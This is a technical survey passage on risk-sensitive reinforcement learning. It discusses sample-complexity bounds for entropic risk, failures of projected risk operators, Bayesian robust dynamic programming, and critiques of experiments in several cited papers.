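Mortensen and Talebi (2026) study how much data an agent needs under the nested entropic criterion in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*. The agent has a generative model, a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action, so it does not need to explore. Their algorithm estimates each transition probability by counting and then runs value iteration. They use rewards between 0 and 1, but by translation invariance the results also hold for costs in that range.

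With S states and A actions, estimating the optimal values to within ε with high probability requires at most about

SA / (ε²(1 − β)²θ²) · exp(2|θ|/(1 − β))

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. For small enough ε, every algorithm needs at least about

SA / (ε²θ²) · exp(|θ|/(1 − β))

samples on some problem. In the risk-neutral case, both bounds are SA/(ε²(1 − β)³), with no exponential. For finding a good policy, the lower bound is of the same order, while the upper bound gains a factor of S or 1/(1 − β)², whichever is smaller.

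The exponent is |θ| times the highest possible total cost. Costs of up to 1,000 with θ = 0.001 are therefore as hard as costs of up to 1 with θ = 1. For costs of up to 1 and β = 0.9, the bounds per state and action, in units of 1/ε², are roughly:

| \|θ\| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 580 | 8.7 million |
| 1 | 22,000 | 49 billion |
| 2 | 120 million | 5.9 × 10¹⁸ |

The gap between the bounds is exponential, and Mortensen and Talebi do not know which bound to improve. The lower bound is uninformative when |θ| is at most (1 − β) log 3, or 0.11 at β = 0.9. But it shows that large risk parameters are impractical in the worst case. At θ = 1, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the exponent in the lower bound from 10 to 100, which would require an infeasible amount of data.

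The lower bound uses simple problems in which each action leads either to a state that costs nothing or to one that costs 1 per period forever, for a discounted total of 10 at β = 0.9. Suppose an action leads to the costly state with probability e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000. Its expected cost is below 0.001, but its entropic risk at θ = 1 is log 2 ≈ 0.69. An agent needs tens of thousands of samples to distinguish this action from a perfectly safe one.

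Mortensen and Talebi also tested their algorithm on RiverSwim, a standard problem in which an agent chooses between a small, easy reward and a large one that it must swim upstream to reach. They used 8 states, β = 0.95, and between 10 and 100 samples per state and action. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy rose with θ, and even increasing θ from 1 to 1.25 raised it substantially. These sample sizes are far too small for the worst-case upper bound to guarantee anything.

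### Projection can break the contraction

When there are too many states to list, the value function is often approximated by a weighted sum of a few features of the state. After each application of T_π, the result must be projected onto the functions that the features can represent. The usual projection Π minimises the squared error averaged over the policy's stationary distribution d. The question is whether the combined operator ΠT_π still has exactly one fixed point.

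In the risk-neutral case, the fixed point survives. Let ‖v‖_d be the square root of the average of v² under d. Projection cannot increase distances in this norm. Taking the expectation over the next state cannot increase them either, because d stays the same from one period to the next. Discounting then makes ΠT_π a contraction.

A risk functional breaks this argument, because d is not stationary under the adversary's probabilities. Consider two states where, whatever the current state, the next state is 2 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 1. The single feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the approximate values are w and 2w for some weight w. Both states cost c per period. With β = 0.9, the true value is 10c in both states. Under ES at level 0.95, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes are all state 2 if w is positive and all state 1 if w is negative. Applying T_π and then projecting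 turns w into

- 0.913c + 1.643w if w ≥ 0,
- 0.913c + 0.822w if w < 0.

If c = 1, this map has no fixed point, and applying it repeatedly from zero gives 0.91, 2.41, 4.88 and so on, growing without bound. If c = −1, meaning the agent earns 1 per period, the map has two fixed points, w ≈ −5.12 and w ≈ 1.42. The larger one gives a positive cost for a process that produces only gains. Yet the exact operator is a contraction for both values of c, and the projected risk-neutral operator has one fixed point for each.

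Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, excluded such cases by limiting the adversary. Their condition, taken from work on robust MDPs, amounts to βM < 1, where M is the largest factor by which the adversary can raise any transition probability. Ruszczyński and Yang later relaxed this to β√(1 + ϰ) < 1, where ϰ is the largest relative change the adversary can make to a probability.

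The square root appears because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. So for two guesses v and w, the squared difference between their evaluations is at most the average of (v − w)² under the adversary's probabilities. That average is at most M times the average under the original probabilities, so taking the square root gives a contraction factor of β√M. This argument requires a limit only on increases in probability, although ϰ also counts decreases.

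For ES at level ℓ, M is at most 1/(1 − ℓ), so the conditions guarantee a unique fixed point only at low levels:

| β | βM < 1 | β√M < 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ℓ below 0.10 | ℓ below 0.19 |
| 0.95 | ℓ below 0.05 | ℓ below 0.10 |
| 0.99 | ℓ below 0.01 | ℓ below 0.02 |

The later condition roughly doubles the permitted level, but at that level the agent still averages the worst 98 per cent of outcomes, so it is almost risk-neutral. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state example, the projected operator remains a contraction up to a level of about 0.77.

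Ruszczyński and Yang also allow nonlinear approximations if the set of representable functions is closed and convex. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition.

Projecting onto functions that are constant on each group of states avoids the problem. The least-squares projection then replaces each state's value with an average over its group. Averaging never increases the largest difference between two functions, so ΠT_π contracts by β in the supremum norm for every monotone and translation-invariant functional. The fixed point is within ‖ΠV − V‖/(1 − β) of the true value V, and this bound is small only if the groups are fine enough to represent V well.

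### Uncertain transition probabilities

An agent that learns from data can also treat its uncertainty about the model as a risk. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* starts with a posterior, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities given the data so far. An inner coherent functional evaluates the cost under each possible model, and an outer one evaluates the results across models:

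(T v)(s) = min over a of ρ_outer( ρ_inner( c(s, a, s′) + βv(s′) ) ).

Neither functional can increase the largest difference between two candidate value functions, so the operator is a contraction with factor β for every posterior. Each posterior therefore gives exactly one bounded value function.

This operator applies the outer functional again in every period, as if a new model were drawn each time. Suppose that, in the two-state chain, the chance of moving from state 1 to state 2 is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal posterior probability. If both functionals are expectations, the operator's unique fixed point gives state 1 a value of 8.18, as if the chance were 0.5. But if one of the two models holds forever, the value is 7.30 or 8.63, so the expected cost under a fixed, unknown model is 7.96 rather than 8.18.

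The difference disappears as the agent learns. The paper bounds the distance between the value under the posterior and the true value by a constant times

(1/(1 − β)) · max over s and a of ρ_outer( total difference between the sampled and true probabilities ).

If both functionals are ES and the agent keeps visiting every state and action often enough, the amount of data that guarantees a given accuracy grows only polynomially with 1/(1 − β), the number of states and the inverse of each tail share 1 − ℓ. ES avoids the exponential growth seen with entropic risk because it limits how much weight a rare outcome can receive in one step.

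The algorithm alternates between updating the posterior and running value iteration. It estimates the operator by sampling models from the posterior and solving convex optimisation problems. The estimates converge to the exact operator as the number of sampled models grows. If every state can be reached from every other and the agent never stops exploring, the computed values end up within τ/(1 − β) of the optimum, where τ is the tolerance at which value iteration stops.

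In one experiment, the agent sees the number of heads in ten coin tosses and can bet on whether the next number will be higher or lower. Each coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. When the probabilities are known, the risk-neutral policy bets except after six heads, while the optimal policy under ES at level 0.8 bets only after 0, 1, 8, 9 or 10 heads. Averaged over 50 runs, the algorithm approached the optimal policy within 2,000 steps for both the expectation and ES at level 0.5. Two distributionally robust learning methods did not, because they minimise the cost under the worst plausible model instead of the actual one.

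### Exponential utility in a trained system

*Beyond Expectation* presents a contraction theorem and a learning system in the same notation, but the theorem does not cover the system. It applies only to the exact nested entropic operator, for finite problems and deterministic policies. The trained system uses a critic that estimates values from 20 features of the state and an actor that adjusts a randomised policy by testing small random changes to its parameters.

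In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff. The cautious agent (θ = 0.01 in terms of costs) stayed furthest from the cliff and took 17.0 steps on average over five training runs, compared with 15.5 for the risk-neutral agent and 15.0 for the risk-seeking one (θ = −0.01). Moves on this grid are deterministic, so under a deterministic policy the entropic evaluation is v(s′) for every θ. The differences must therefore come from randomness in the agent's own policy or from the learning algorithm, rather than from the operator in the theorem.

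The portfolio experiment trained agents on US share prices from 2013 to 2019 and tested them on 2021 to 2023. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its standard deviation, and the drawdown is the largest fall from a peak, added up without compounding:

| Agent | Total return | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.10 | +46% | 24.9% | −0.86 |
| θ = 0.05 | +24% | 13.4% | −0.40 |
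| θ = 0.01 | +22% | 23.1% | 0.06 |
| θ = 0 | −90% | 129.8% | −0.68 |
| θ = −0.01 | −85% | 213.1% | −1.48 |
| Distributional method with ES | +47% | 19.1% | 0.66 |

All three cautious agents made money, while every agent with θ ≤ 0 lost at least half its capital. The agent with θ = 0.01, selected using data from 2020, did worse on all three measures than the distributional method, which learns the whole distribution of returns.

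The figures in the first two rows are inconsistent. A positive compounded return requires a positive average return, so the Sharpe ratio must also be positive when the risk-free rate is zero, the rate the paper uses to select agents.

In a third experiment, agents controlled insulin in a simulated diabetes patient. The cautious agent kept blood glucose stable, while a risk-neutral baseline drove it to fatally low levels. The baseline used a different learning algorithm, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of θ.

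The largest gap between theorem and system is in the critic. It replaces the logarithm of the expectation with the dual form, using a learned model q of the transitions. The dual form subtracts the relative entropy between q and the true probabilities, which the critic cannot compute, so it uses the logarithm of q at the observed next state instead. If q has learned the true probabilities, the relative entropy is zero, but the substitute averages to minus the entropy H of the next state. As the paper acknowledges, the critic then performs ordinary risk-neutral learning with an altered reward. In terms of costs, its equation is

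V(s) = c(s) − (β/θ) H(s) + β E[V(s′)].

For a cautious agent, this lowers the apparent cost of unpredictable transitions, whereas entropic risk raises it. At θ = 0.01 and β = 0.9, a fair coin flip lowers the apparent cost by 62. The trained critic may behave differently because its model and features are imperfect. In CliffWalking, an older entropic learning method without this term also produced longer routes for the cautious agent, so the term alone is unlikely to explain the longer routes.

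*Beyond Expectation* proves that the critic's parameters converge if a penalty on large parameters is strong enough and the updates follow the gradient of a particular loss. They converge to the minimiser of that loss, which need not be close to the true value function. The practical update treats its target as fixed, so it does not follow the gradient that the proof assumes. A separate theorem shows that, if the critic's estimates become accurate enough, the actor approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it. The experiments did not use the paper's policy iteration algorithm, to which the contraction theorem does apply.
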